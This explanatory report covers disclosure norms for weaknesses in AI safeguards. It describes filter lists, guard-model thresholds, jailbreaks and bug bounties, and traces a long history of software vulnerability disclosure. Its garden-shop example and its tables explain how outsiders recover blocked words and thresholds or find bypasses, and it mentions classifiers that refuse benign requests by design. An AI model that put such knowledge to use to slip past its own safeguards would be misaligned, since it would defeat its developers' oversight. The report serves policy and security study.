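# Disclosure norms for the contents and weaknesses of AI safeguards

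## What AI safeguards contain and what a finder can disclose

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from giving harmful or unwanted output, such as a list of blocked words, a filtering model, training that teaches a chatbot to refuse, or monitoring of how people use the system. Developers, the organisations that run these measures and can change them, keep many of the details private. Outsiders sometimes recover those details, for instance by sending a system many requests and comparing the replies, or find a way round the safeguard. Disclosure norms are the customs and rules about what these finders should do next, whether to publish, tell the developer and wait, share the finding with a few chosen parties, or keep quiet. Software security settled on such norms over several decades, but those for AI safeguards are still forming.

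### Between the request and the answer

The simplest safeguard is a filter list. A program checks text against a set of words, phrases or concepts and blocks or rewrites any match. In an overview of its safety work, OpenAI (2025) lists blocklists among its guardrails, along with hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files.

A guard model, or safety classifier, is a separate and usually smaller AI model that reads the request, the answer or both, and estimates how harmful they are. It responds to meaning as well as exact words, so it can catch a request that a filter list would miss. It can also be wrong, and someone has to choose the score that counts as too high. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a set-up that blocks any request scoring above an upper threshold. A request with a middling score reaches the main model, but the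 guard model then checks the answer too. With input filtering on, the guard model stopped 517 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 181 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a second test set. It also stopped 24 safe XSTest prompts.

Some developers deliberately accept such errors. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, describes a "safety margin" in which the classifiers trigger on some requests that are probably benign, and these are refused, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

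Refusal training works inside the main model. Developers write refusal rules, which set out what the model should decline to do, and train the model to follow them. They also use adversarial training, in which they attack the model themselves and teach it to resist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research on AI risks, notes that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. This matters for disclosure because developers cannot use an attack in training if nobody has shown it to them.

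The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. A shop that builds a chatbot on another company's model would typically write its own system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests when Anthropic tested a later model on its own website.

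The last layer is monitoring, in which a developer reviews past use for patterns of abuse that no single message reveals and can close accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this layer as "offline detection and threat disruption", on top of trained refusals and classifiers. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. Monitoring can also flag researchers, because someone probing a safeguard can look much like an abuser.

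Developers call this stacking of imperfect layers defence in depth, and it complicates any claim to have broken a safeguard. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the main model without the production safeguards, and states that they measure only one layer. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic has similarly said that its classifiers are separate from the model, so a user who talks the model out of refusing has not switched them off. A finder therefore needs to know which layers the finding gets past before deciding how dangerous it is to publish.

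### Rules, mechanism and bypass

A finder may learn a safeguard's rules, meaning what the system blocks. They may learn its mechanism, that is, which layer does the blocking, in what order, and at what score. Or they may find a bypass, a method that gets past the safeguard.

A hypothetical online garden shop runs a chatbot on a model it rents from a large developer. The chatbot's filter list contains insults, the names of two rival shops and the word "recall", because the shop once sold a faulty heater and doesn't want the chatbot to discuss it. A guard model scores every message from 0 to 100. It blocks messages that score above 80, also checks the chatbot's answers to those that score between 50 and 80, and lets the rest through. One finder recovers the word list, another works out the two thresholds, and a third finds a phrasing that gets the chatbot to explain how to hurt someone with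 the shop's pesticides.

| Finding | A customer | A critic of the shop | An attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word list (rules) | Learns that the chatbot's silence about a recall means nothing, and looks elsewhere | Has evidence that the shop suppresses a safety notice | Learns which words to avoid, but still faces the guard model |
| The thresholds (mechanism) | Learns why a question about ant poison got no answer | Can argue that the shop blocks too much or too little | Knows what score to stay under and which messages escape the second check |
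| The phrasing (bypass) | Gains almost nothing from the wording | Needs to know that it exists and what it yields | Has everything needed |

It makes sense to ask about each kind of finding separately, because the word list is most useful to the customer and the phrasing is most useful to the attacker. The kinds do overlap, though. A filter list is both a rule and a mechanism, because anyone who knows the exact words can respell them to get past the filter. A general rule, such as "no help with malware", is far less useful to an attacker.

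Developers already draw this kind of line in their own publications. Anthropic has published four categories of cybersecurity request for Fable 5, running from prohibited to benign, with examples of each. These show that the classifiers should block ransomware and allow log analysis, but they don't include the scores at which the classifiers trigger. Anthropic also publishes its system prompts. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that operate while a model is in use, records the same split for one multi-layered system, where the policy text is high-level and the classifier's weights and thresholds are proprietary. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers differ widely in how much they share about their safeguards.

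A finder's work is still useful when the rules are published. Anthropic's lists describe what it intends its classifiers to do, but someone who tests them may find that what they block differs from what was intended, and that difference is often the newsworthy part.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. The definitions differ slightly, so a method that unlocks every kind of cyberattack but nothing in biology is universal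 under Anthropic's definition and could be a borderline case under CNAS's.

In a well-defended system, universal jailbreaks are much harder to find than task-specific ones. A public bug bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 jailbreak attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. It produced two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal one, according to Anthropic figures reported by SC Media. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) automatically combined more than 60 common jailbreaks and tested them on four companies' flagship models. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them, but many universal jailbreaks worked on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

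A safeguard that withstands the common jailbreak methods can still fail against others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both test models for such weaknesses, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, 2026).

"Universal" in this sense refers to the range of requests a jailbreak works on, and a universal jailbreak may not work on other companies' models. The term can be confusing because *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, uses "universal flaws" for weaknesses that can affect many systems at once.

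Such transfer is unsurprising because most developers use similar training methods and overlapping text from the internet. The resulting models approximate the line between requests to refuse and requests to answer, and the approximation is worst where examples are scarce. Researchers have found, for instance, that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data. Two companies that both train mostly on English text will probably share that weakness even if they share no code.

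Another, simpler reason is that many products run on the same model. People use Claude, for example, through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' software. In the garden shop's case, the pesticide phrasing may well exploit a weakness in the rented model, so the shop, the model's maker and every other business renting it have a stake in the finding.

### The finder's options and who bears the cost

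Full disclosure means publishing all the details at once, with or without notice to the developer. *Disclosure Choices*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, gives the reasoning: users see the whole problem, can demand action and can protect themselves, and other researchers can reproduce the result. This reasoning applies well to the shop's word list but less well to a serious jailbreak, because users of an online chatbot can do little to fix it, and the likely victim is whoever the attacker targets with the chatbot's help, often not the user. Other developers and governments learn of the weakness at the same time as attackers, who can use it until somebody fixes it.

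CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and the two negotiate a publication date, sometimes through a third party. The agreed silence, called an embargo, gives the developer time to repair the safeguard, and the public gets an account later. Meanwhile, users keep trusting a safeguard that does not work, and attackers who already know the weakness keep their advantage.

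Other developers may also lose out. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of reports do not pass them on by default, so a finder whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has to report it five times. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) counts this among the main problems in the field. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) discusses one remedy, a coordination centre that routes reports by tag. Meta, for example, would subscribe to reports about its Llama models, and a government agency to reports about anything that affects cybersecurity.

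Restricted sharing gives the details only to chosen parties. *AI Security Leaderboard*, for example, omits the operational details of the jailbreaks from its public version. The frontier companies received the full version before release, and government bodies, AI safety institutes, other frontier developers and established security researchers can request it. This arrangement serves governments and rival developers better than a private report to one company would. It serves independent critics less well, because those not on the list must take the results on trust. Each added recipient also increases the risk of a leak.

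A finder can keep a weakness from the public in two ways. One is to tell nobody and hope that attackers never discover it. The other is to tell only the developer and let the developer decide whether to publish anything. Most bug bounties still require this second approach, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a guide from the disclose.io project. The developer can then fix the weakness without bad press, but if it ignores the report, users, other developers and governments may never hear of the weakness. It is hard to establish how well secrecy works. CERT/CC observes that data on the outcomes are scarce because the flaws are, by definition, hidden.

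A finder can also publish part of a finding, alone or alongside a private report. MLCommons, which runs a benchmark that measures resistance to jailbreaks, publishes the results but keeps the specific attack texts private.

### The questions on which the choice turns

If attackers would find the weakness anyway, silence protects nobody for long and mostly keeps the public ignorant. The jailbreaks in *AI Security Leaderboard* combined common techniques, which suggests that a determined attacker would not need the finder's help, at least on the weaker systems. Attackers are less likely to find a method on their own if it took specialists months to develop.

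The seriousness of a jailbreak depends partly on how much it helps attackers. One that yields only what any search engine yields embarrasses the developer but does little other harm. Anthropic proposes measuring this gain against the tools attackers already have, so the same finding can become less serious as those tools improve.

The shop can delete "recall" from its list in a minute, but whether developers can fix jailbreaks is in dispute. Google has said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. An embargo gives the developer time to fix the weakness if they are right, but if Google is right, a few months may not be enough.

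Reporting may not be safe for the finder, because probing a model for harmful output breaks most developers' terms of use. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith, may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because ordinary security channels often exclude them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a finder who does get into an official programme must choose between signing an agreement that can keep the finding secret indefinitely and posting it on social media, as many jailbreakers do.

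## How software security arrived at disclosure deadlines

People who found flaws in ordinary software in the early 1990s faced a similar choice. They could report a flaw privately to the vendor (the company that makes the software) and perhaps wait years for a repair, or post it where attackers would read it too. Much of the field has since settled on coordinated disclosure with a deadline, which lets the finder publish a set number of days after reporting the flaw to the vendor. Finders and vendors still disagree about how long the deadline should be, and AI has recently made it shorter.

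### Private reports and public lists

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software's makers did not intend, such as reading other people's files. An exploit is code that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change that fixes it. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US military's research agency responded by setting up CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how CERT/CC brokered fixes among the affected vendors and published advisories once patches were out.

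Vendors benefited from this arrangement because the public usually heard nothing about a flaw until a patch was ready. Finders gained an intermediary that vendors took seriously, but gave up control over when the flaw was made public. The people who ran the affected computers benefited least, because they could not guard against flaws they had never heard of and vendors had no deadline for fixing them. They complained that reported flaws went unfixed while intruders traded them, and that the eventual advisories had too little detail for them to tell whether a machine was vulnerable.

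Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993 largely because of such complaints. Subscribers described flaws in full, often with working exploits, and discussed how to repair them. An administrator who read the list could test a machine the same day and switch off the faulty program, and a vendor could no longer deny that the flaw existed. But intruders also subscribed, and a vendor sometimes learned of a flaw in its own product only when the intruders did.

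### The first deadlines

In 2000 a researcher who used the name Rain Forest Puppy wrote RFPolicy, a short set of terms that the finder of a flaw could send to the vendor with a report. The vendor had five working days to reply. If it replied, the finder was supposed to help reproduce the flaw and hold off publishing while the vendor kept in touch and gave good reasons for needing time. If the vendor went silent for more than five working days, the finder could publish. RFPolicy set no deadline for the patch itself, so a vendor could take months over it as long as it kept in touch.

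In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair meant changing a technical standard. Administrators now had a date by which they could expect to learn of a flaw, and vendors still had several weeks' notice before publication. CERT/CC did not distribute exploits.

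Microsoft thought publication had already gone too far. Scott Culp, who managed the company's Security Response Center, which handled reports of flaws in its products, objected to "information anarchy", the practice of publishing step-by-step exploit instructions without regard to how people would use them. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, listed five worms, including Code Red and Nimda, that had spread within a year and done billions of dollars of damage. Culp called the people who wrote the worms criminals, but argued that security researchers had given them "blueprints for building these weapons". The trade magazine eWeek replied in an editorial, *Killing the Messenger*, that Microsoft was blaming others for its own mistakes and had a response centre but no "prevention center".

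Code Red gave some support to both sides. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about a month before the worm spread, but many owners hadn't installed it. A deadline for vendors doesn't shorten the delay between a patch's release and its installation, and finders have disagreed ever since about how much to publish during that delay.

Coordinated disclosure later became a formal standard. ISO/IEC 29147, published in 2014 and revised in 2018, describes how vendors should receive reports, reply to finders and publish advisories. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the vendor's internal work on a reported flaw. Neither sets a number of days before publication, so a finder and a vendor who both followed the standards could still disagree about when to publish.

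### Project Zero's 90 days

Google launched Project Zero in July 2014 to look for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including other companies' products. For more than a decade before that, its researchers had let vendors choose when to make vulnerabilities public. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months under that arrangement and some never came. Project Zero gave every vendor 90 days to fix a vulnerability and then published the details.

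The main reason for deadlines was rediscovery, the chance that attackers would find the same flaw. A slow repair harms nobody if only the finder and the vendor know about the flaw. But Project Zero saw growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the flaws that defenders reported, so every month of delay put users at risk.

Critics objected that publishing an unpatched flaw puts users in danger. Project Zero replied that the short-term effect on attackers was neutral. A real attack usually chains several flaws together, and a typical report describes only one of them. Anyone with the skill to build the rest could usually have built a similar attack without the report. This reply was reasonable while exploits were hard to develop, but it gets weaker as they become easier to develop.

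Project Zero revised its rules several times, mostly to deal with the days just before and after the deadline. Its first disclosures exposed flaws in Apple and Microsoft products that the companies had not fixed in time. In one case, a vendor's monthly update was due two days after the deadline. Project Zero responded in February 2015 by giving vendors that had already scheduled a patch a 14-day grace period and no longer letting deadlines fall on weekends or public holidays, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

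Vendors that patched quickly had a different complaint. Project Zero could publish as soon as a patch came out, so a company that fixed a flaw in three weeks might see the details online before most customers had updated. In 2020 the team tried waiting the full 90 days by default, whether or not the vendor had fixed the flaw. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* lists more thorough patches and better adoption by customers among the aims.

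Under its *90+30 policy*, which lasted from 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero published the details of a flaw 30 days after the vendor released a patch, provided the patch came within 90 days. A patch on day 47, for example, meant publication on day 77. Without a patch, the details came out on day 90, unless the vendor asked for the 14-day grace period, in which case they came out on day 120. For a flaw that attackers were already using, the vendor had seven days and could ask for three more.

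By 2025 Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that stayed private for 216 days. Project Zero declined by default to share reports with other affected organisations, because it had seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. When a vendor said it would not fix a flaw, the team published straight away, reasoning that a bug the vendor doesn't treat as a security problem needs no embargo. The same rule applied to AI would let a finder publish a jailbreak immediately if the developer refuses to treat jailbreaks as security flaws.

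In July 2025 Project Zero kept its deadline but began naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, without giving technical details. Willis (2025), a member of the team, explained that a chip maker may fix its driver long before device makers pass the fix on. With early notice, device makers would know to ask for the fix. Willis acknowledged that this could bring unwelcome attention to vendors that no device makers depend on.

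### Working through Anthropic's policy

Anthropic now acts as a finder on a large scale, using Claude to look for flaws in other people's software. Much of that software is open source, meaning anyone can read the code, and its maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the timelines for flaws the company reports on or after 1 January 2027. Earlier reports keep the old 90-day deadline. A separate policy generally covers flaws that outsiders find in Anthropic's own systems.

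A human researcher normally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it to the maintainer. Anthropic states in the report that AI found the flaw and includes a candidate patch if it has one. Once the report is sent, the maintainer has 30 days if the flaw is of critical or high severity and 45 days otherwise. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.

Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw in an image-processing library on 1 February 2027. The policy would give these dates:

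| What happens | Anthropic's next step |
|---|---|
| The maintainer never replies | It aims to contact an outside coordinator on 16 February (day 15) and publishes on 3 March (day 30) |
| The maintainer releases a patch on 21 February (day 20) | It publishes full technical details around 23 March (day 50) |
| The maintainer is close to a fix and asks for an extension | It can wait until 17 March (day 44) |
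| The maintainer rates the flaw as medium severity and Anthropic accepts this | It publishes on 18 March (day 45) |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | It aims to publish on 8 February (day 7), or 15 February with an extension |

Maintainers have some power over the date through the severity rating in the fourth row. Anthropic says it will generally defer to them in disagreements about severity, so a maintainer who argues successfully for a lower rating gains 15 days. But if a flaw is under attack, the seven-day deadline applies whatever the rating.

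The policy's wording on patches is confusing. Anthropic aims to share details with defenders when the deadline passes or a patch appears, whichever is earlier, but also says it will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. VulnCheck, a security company, called the equivalent sentences in the earlier version contradictory. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to a basic warning and the second to the information needed to build an exploit. The policy doesn't state that distinction, and a maintainer planning a release would want to know what becomes public on the day of the patch.

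Anthropic also leaves itself discretion over timing. It may allow more time when a repair is unusually complex, and it aims to warn everyone affected before publishing a flaw that affects many projects. It may publish sooner after a patch if the details are already circulating. The deadline was not automatic under the old policy. In November 2026 the company was still holding back serious reports that had passed their 90 days, and it gave the maintainers 30 more, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Volunteers may welcome that flexibility, but a deadline puts less pressure on a vendor that expects the finder not to enforce it.

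### Why AI shortened the clock

Project Zero announced its own change three days before Anthropic did. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets out a rule called "Full X", under which the team publishes X days after the report whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. X is now 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The rule removes the grace period and the 30 days after a patch. Flaws under active attack still follow a separate Google policy, and the team can still make rare exceptions for cases like Spectre.

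Both organisations say that a reported flaw is less likely to stay secret than it used to be. Anthropic writes that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Neither announcement gives a rate. In one case from October 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and the security company Wiz found the same flaw independently. Both were defenders, so the case doesn't show how often attackers also find such flaws.

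AI has also made patches more useful to attackers. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the weakness that was fixed, then attack people who have not updated. This used to take skilled work but can now take half an hour, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Open-source projects are especially exposed because their developers often discuss and test a repair in public before releasing it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can use this public activity to build exploits while the embargo is still formally in place.

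Project Zero and Anthropic draw different conclusions from this. Silvanovich argues that a wait after the patch protects nobody, since attackers can read the patch, and that it gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic has cut its wait from 45 days to 30 but still keeps one to give users time to install the patch. Project Zero's argument is stronger when attackers have capable models and watch for new patches. Anthropic's wait may still slow down attackers who would only copy a published exploit, and the value of slowing them down depends on how many there are.

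Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Anthropic gives maintainers less time for serious flaws because those do the most damage. Project Zero uses one deadline for every flaw it reports, and says it reports only substantial ones anyway. In Silvanovich's view, severity affects how badly an attack hurts users but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw.

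The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried most about the transition. If the team cut the deadline overnight, it would publish flaws that companies could not yet fix in time. Some vendors might put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones that came without a deadline. Others might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. For these reasons, the team phased in the change over 14 months, and Silvanovich accepts that delay still has some benefit in the short term. This caution makes sense because the team's earlier defence of publishing unpatched flaws assumed that turning a report into an attack was hard, and AI now does much of that work.

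Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and says it can no longer negotiate over each one. A fixed date removes the negotiation, but someone still has to write the patches. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Some of the reports were presumably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling the company. Even so, a volunteer with dozens of reports waiting will find a 30-day deadline hard to meet. Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending a large batch, and that models can help write the fixes.

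OpenAI has never set a disclosure deadline. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) states that it does not commit to strict publication timelines and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor is unreachable or has not acted diligently, or if the law requires it. This is close to the arrangement that Project Zero's researchers abandoned in 2014, although OpenAI keeps more freedom to act when a vendor stalls.

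The PHP response shows why a finder might want that flexibility. It lasted two months, so a strict 30-day deadline would have expired about halfway through. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the general plan OpenAI developed from the experience. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a patch. They then give a head start to organisations that can protect many users, such as hosting companies, before bringing in governments and more operators. After the patch is out, they publish guidance and help people install it. Each organisation receives only the detail its job requires, and the maintainers decide who hears early. Project Zero avoided this kind of sharing because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI hasn't settled how to weigh that risk or how long the embargo should last, and has asked maintainers and researchers for advice on both.

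### Bug bounties and the return of secrecy

While finders were setting deadlines, companies were starting to pay for reports. Netscape, which made an early web browser, ran a bug bounty in 1995, and bounties became common in the 2010s as large technology companies and specialist platforms adopted them. Finders get money and usually permission to test, while the company gets reports that might otherwise have gone to a mailing list or a criminal buyer. Many bounties are private, open only to researchers who accept an invitation and its terms, which often include a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

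Under RFPolicy or a 90-day deadline, the vendor has a reason to hurry because the finder remains free to publish. A finder who signs an NDA with no end date gives up that freedom, so the vendor can take as long as it likes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the earlier norm was an embargo of a few months, during which finders could still warn other affected parties privately. They cite legal scholars who have documented that the spread of bounty NDAs is eroding that norm.

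Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and helped establish coordinated disclosure, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". She added that the finder may not get paid. A company usually pays only for reports it accepts, so a researcher whose report is rejected can go unpaid and still be barred from publishing.

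In its policy for reporting flaws in other companies' software, OpenAI says it generally will not take part in bug bounties but gives no reason. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both attach NDAs to bounties for jailbreaks of their own models.

An NDA also binds only the people who sign it. In 2026 an independent researcher publicly disclosed six vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave treat the episode as a warning to vendors that make legal threats or break commitments to finders.

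## The case for publishing everything at once

The case for full disclosure, the practice that the Bugtraq mailing list made common, rests on three claims. The first is that attackers already know about the weakness or will soon find it, so secrecy mostly keeps honest people ignorant. The second is that secrecy mainly protects the developer from embarrassment while other people carry the risk. The third is that developers fix a weakness only when the public knows about it. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, if attackers knew about a flaw but the developer always fixed reported flaws, a private email would work as well as a public post.

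### The lock controversy of 1851

The argument is older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs told a group of scientific men at the Great Exhibition in London that anyone with the right method could easily pick any lock made in Britain. He then opened a lock by Chubb, a leading English maker, in a few minutes. When people who had not been there questioned the test, Hobbs invited Chubb to watch him try to pick one of its locks on a strong-room door in Westminster. Nobody from the firm came, but eleven witnesses saw him open the lock in 25 minutes and lock it again in seven.

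Bramah, another famous maker, had for years displayed a padlock in its shop window with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. Hobbs did so after 51 hours of work over 16 days. Bramah paid him but protested that nobody had watched the work.

In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), edited by Charles Tomlinson, Hobbs and Dodd explained how Hobbs had opened both locks. In response to the worry that such a book would teach people to steal, they wrote that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and knew more about lock-picking than any author could teach them. They compared the book to recent reports on how London milkmen adulterated milk, which informed customers about tricks the milkmen already knew.

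The makers did improve their locks. Bramah took the padlock apart and found that the sliders were iron instead of steel, the keyhole was too large and the barrel was about half the proper length. The firm wrote in 1853 that it had corrected all these defects. Chubb added notches that blocked the published method, although Hobbs and Dodd thought a skilful person could still make a false key.

*Fraser's Magazine* complained in 1852 that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". The same article noted that the *Encyclopædia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, but that luckily very few people knew. If that is right, the claim that attackers already know was too strong, since most burglars had missed a published method. But lockmakers had apparently not dealt with it, and improved their locks only after a public defeat.

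Even this book did not publish everything. E. B. Denison, the inventor of one new lock, knew how a thief with occasional access to it while it was open might make a false key. The book omits the method because "it is not advisable to publish" it, and Denison offered to explain the remedy privately to manufacturers.

### Schneier's argument from incentives

The security writer Bruce Schneier is the best-known modern defender of full disclosure. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), he answered Culp's essay on "information anarchy" by accusing Microsoft of leading an effort to restrict information about vulnerabilities. His *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) gives the economic reasoning.

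A software flaw harms its users much more than the company that wrote the software. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. Schneier argues that a company in this position will treat a flaw as a public relations problem, so users who want a patch have to make that problem worse.

Schneier supports this with a short history. At first, finders reported flaws privately, and companies ignored the reports or threatened to sue. Finders then announced flaws but withheld the details. Companies called these flaws "theoretical" and kept ignoring them until somebody wrote an exploit. According to Schneier, companies started fixing flaws only when finders published complete details.

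The externality is probably larger for AI safeguards than for ordinary software. People who buy insecure software suffer from it themselves and can switch to a competitor. The victims of a jailbroken chatbot are often not its users, so they can't put pressure on its developer by switching. Developers may therefore need even more outside pressure than software companies did.

However, the threat of full disclosure can be enough to put pressure on vendors. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Faux" Disclosure* (2006) objected to an earlier post by Schneier on the grounds that this threat is what makes vendors act. Schneier largely agrees in his 2007 essay, where he calls a head start for the vendor "a good idea" only as long as the finder can still publish everything if the vendor does nothing.

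The threat of publication gives a developer reason to treat finders well only if the finder holds back when the developer cooperates. A finder who publishes everything on the first day regardless removes that reason. Schneier's reasoning is therefore a strong case for the right to publish everything and against indefinite non-disclosure agreements, but a weaker case for using that right every time.

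### Kerckhoffs's principle

Supporters of openness also appeal to the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Another of Hobbs's contests illustrates this. In September 1851 Hobbs gave a London locksmith named Garbutt thirty days to pick an American bank lock. Garbutt saw the lock in pieces beforehand and kept a smaller one of the same design throughout the trial. But the key had ten movable parts, and Hobbs rearranged them in another room before locking the lock. Garbutt knew everything except their order, and he failed to open the lock.

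Ten parts can go in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. At one a minute, trying them all would take about seven years. A six-part key has only 720 orders, which would take twelve hours. Another locksmith who had copied a six-part key found the right order in just under seven hours.

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, made a similar idea into a rule for military ciphers. His *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) listed six requirements for a cipher, including that the system should not need secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble, and that the key should be easy to remember and change. He objected to relying on the secrecy of codebooks, tables and machines, because an army would have to give them to so many people that any battle might expose them. Kerckhoffs urged the French war ministry to choose a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring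 countries could copy.

Kerckhoffs also defended publishing the weaknesses of existing ciphers. He wrote that people were not bad citizens for exposing something that foreign enemies could one day exploit all too easily.

Kerckhoffs’ principle does not require publication, though it is often quoted as if it did. In *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives a more general version, that any secret can leak, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. On a web page about the original article, Petitcolas adds that designers should treat the method as public while they create it, but that it need not actually be public. The principle is therefore addressed to developers. It implies that publishing the design of a well-built safeguard should do little harm. If publication does cause harm, the developer built the safeguard badly, but the people harmed may have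 had no part in building it.

### Looking for the key in a guard model

A cipher stays safe after its design leaks because the key is still secret. Applying this principle to AI requires saying what counts as the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems, tells researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. It allows a defence to keep a small secret if the defender can efficiently generate a new one after a leak and an attacker cannot learn anything about the secret by querying the system.

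The parts of an AI safeguard do badly on these tests:

| Possible secret | Can the defender replace it easily? | Can an attacker learn it through requests? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the parts in Hobbs's key | Yes, in minutes | Garbutt could not in thirty days |
| Filter list | Only partly, because the forbidden topics stay the same | Yes, by comparing replies |
| System prompt | Yes, by rewriting it | Yes, if the model recites it |
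| Guard model's blocking threshold | Yes, but most other values work worse | Roughly, by finding where blocking starts |
| Guard model's learned behaviour | No, it needs retraining | Yes, at least some of its errors |

The threshold looks most like a key, but it has only a few sensible settings. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents a fully open-source guard model whose operators can change the forbidden categories and the sensitivity for each request, so the design is public and the settings are adjustable. Every order of the parts in Hobbs's key protected the lock equally well, whereas a guard model blocks many innocent requests if its threshold is too low and lets harmful ones through if it is too high. An attacker may not need to know the setting anyway, because a harmful request that the guard model misclassifies as harmless will get a low score and pass under almost any threshold.

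Those mistakes are the main difficulty because, unlike the key to a lock, they may be known to an attacker but not to the developer. More training data can reduce the number of mistakes a guard model makes, but CNAS points out that some will always remain. Keeping the model's internal numbers private does not hide them all, since the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has developed a way to find jailbreaks using only a closed system's responses. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) concluded that a secret design makes more work for an attacker but adds little security, partly because insiders can leak the model.

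Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a classifier with a secret block that serves as a key. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can see every output, but does not know the key. A key might help protect a guard model against attacks tuned to one exact version of it. It would probably help less against a jailbreak that exploits a gap in the training data, because changing the key would not close the gap.

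A published jailbreak is more like a published method of breaking a cipher than a leaked design. Changing the key does not fix a broken cipher, and Kerckhoffs's remedy was to adopt a better cipher. A developer can also replace a guard model, but the replacement will have errors of its own. Kerckhoffs's principle is a good argument for publishing filter lists and system prompts, since a safeguard that depends on hiding them was already weak, but it is a much weaker argument for publishing a working bypass.

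### Pliny and Claude Fable 5

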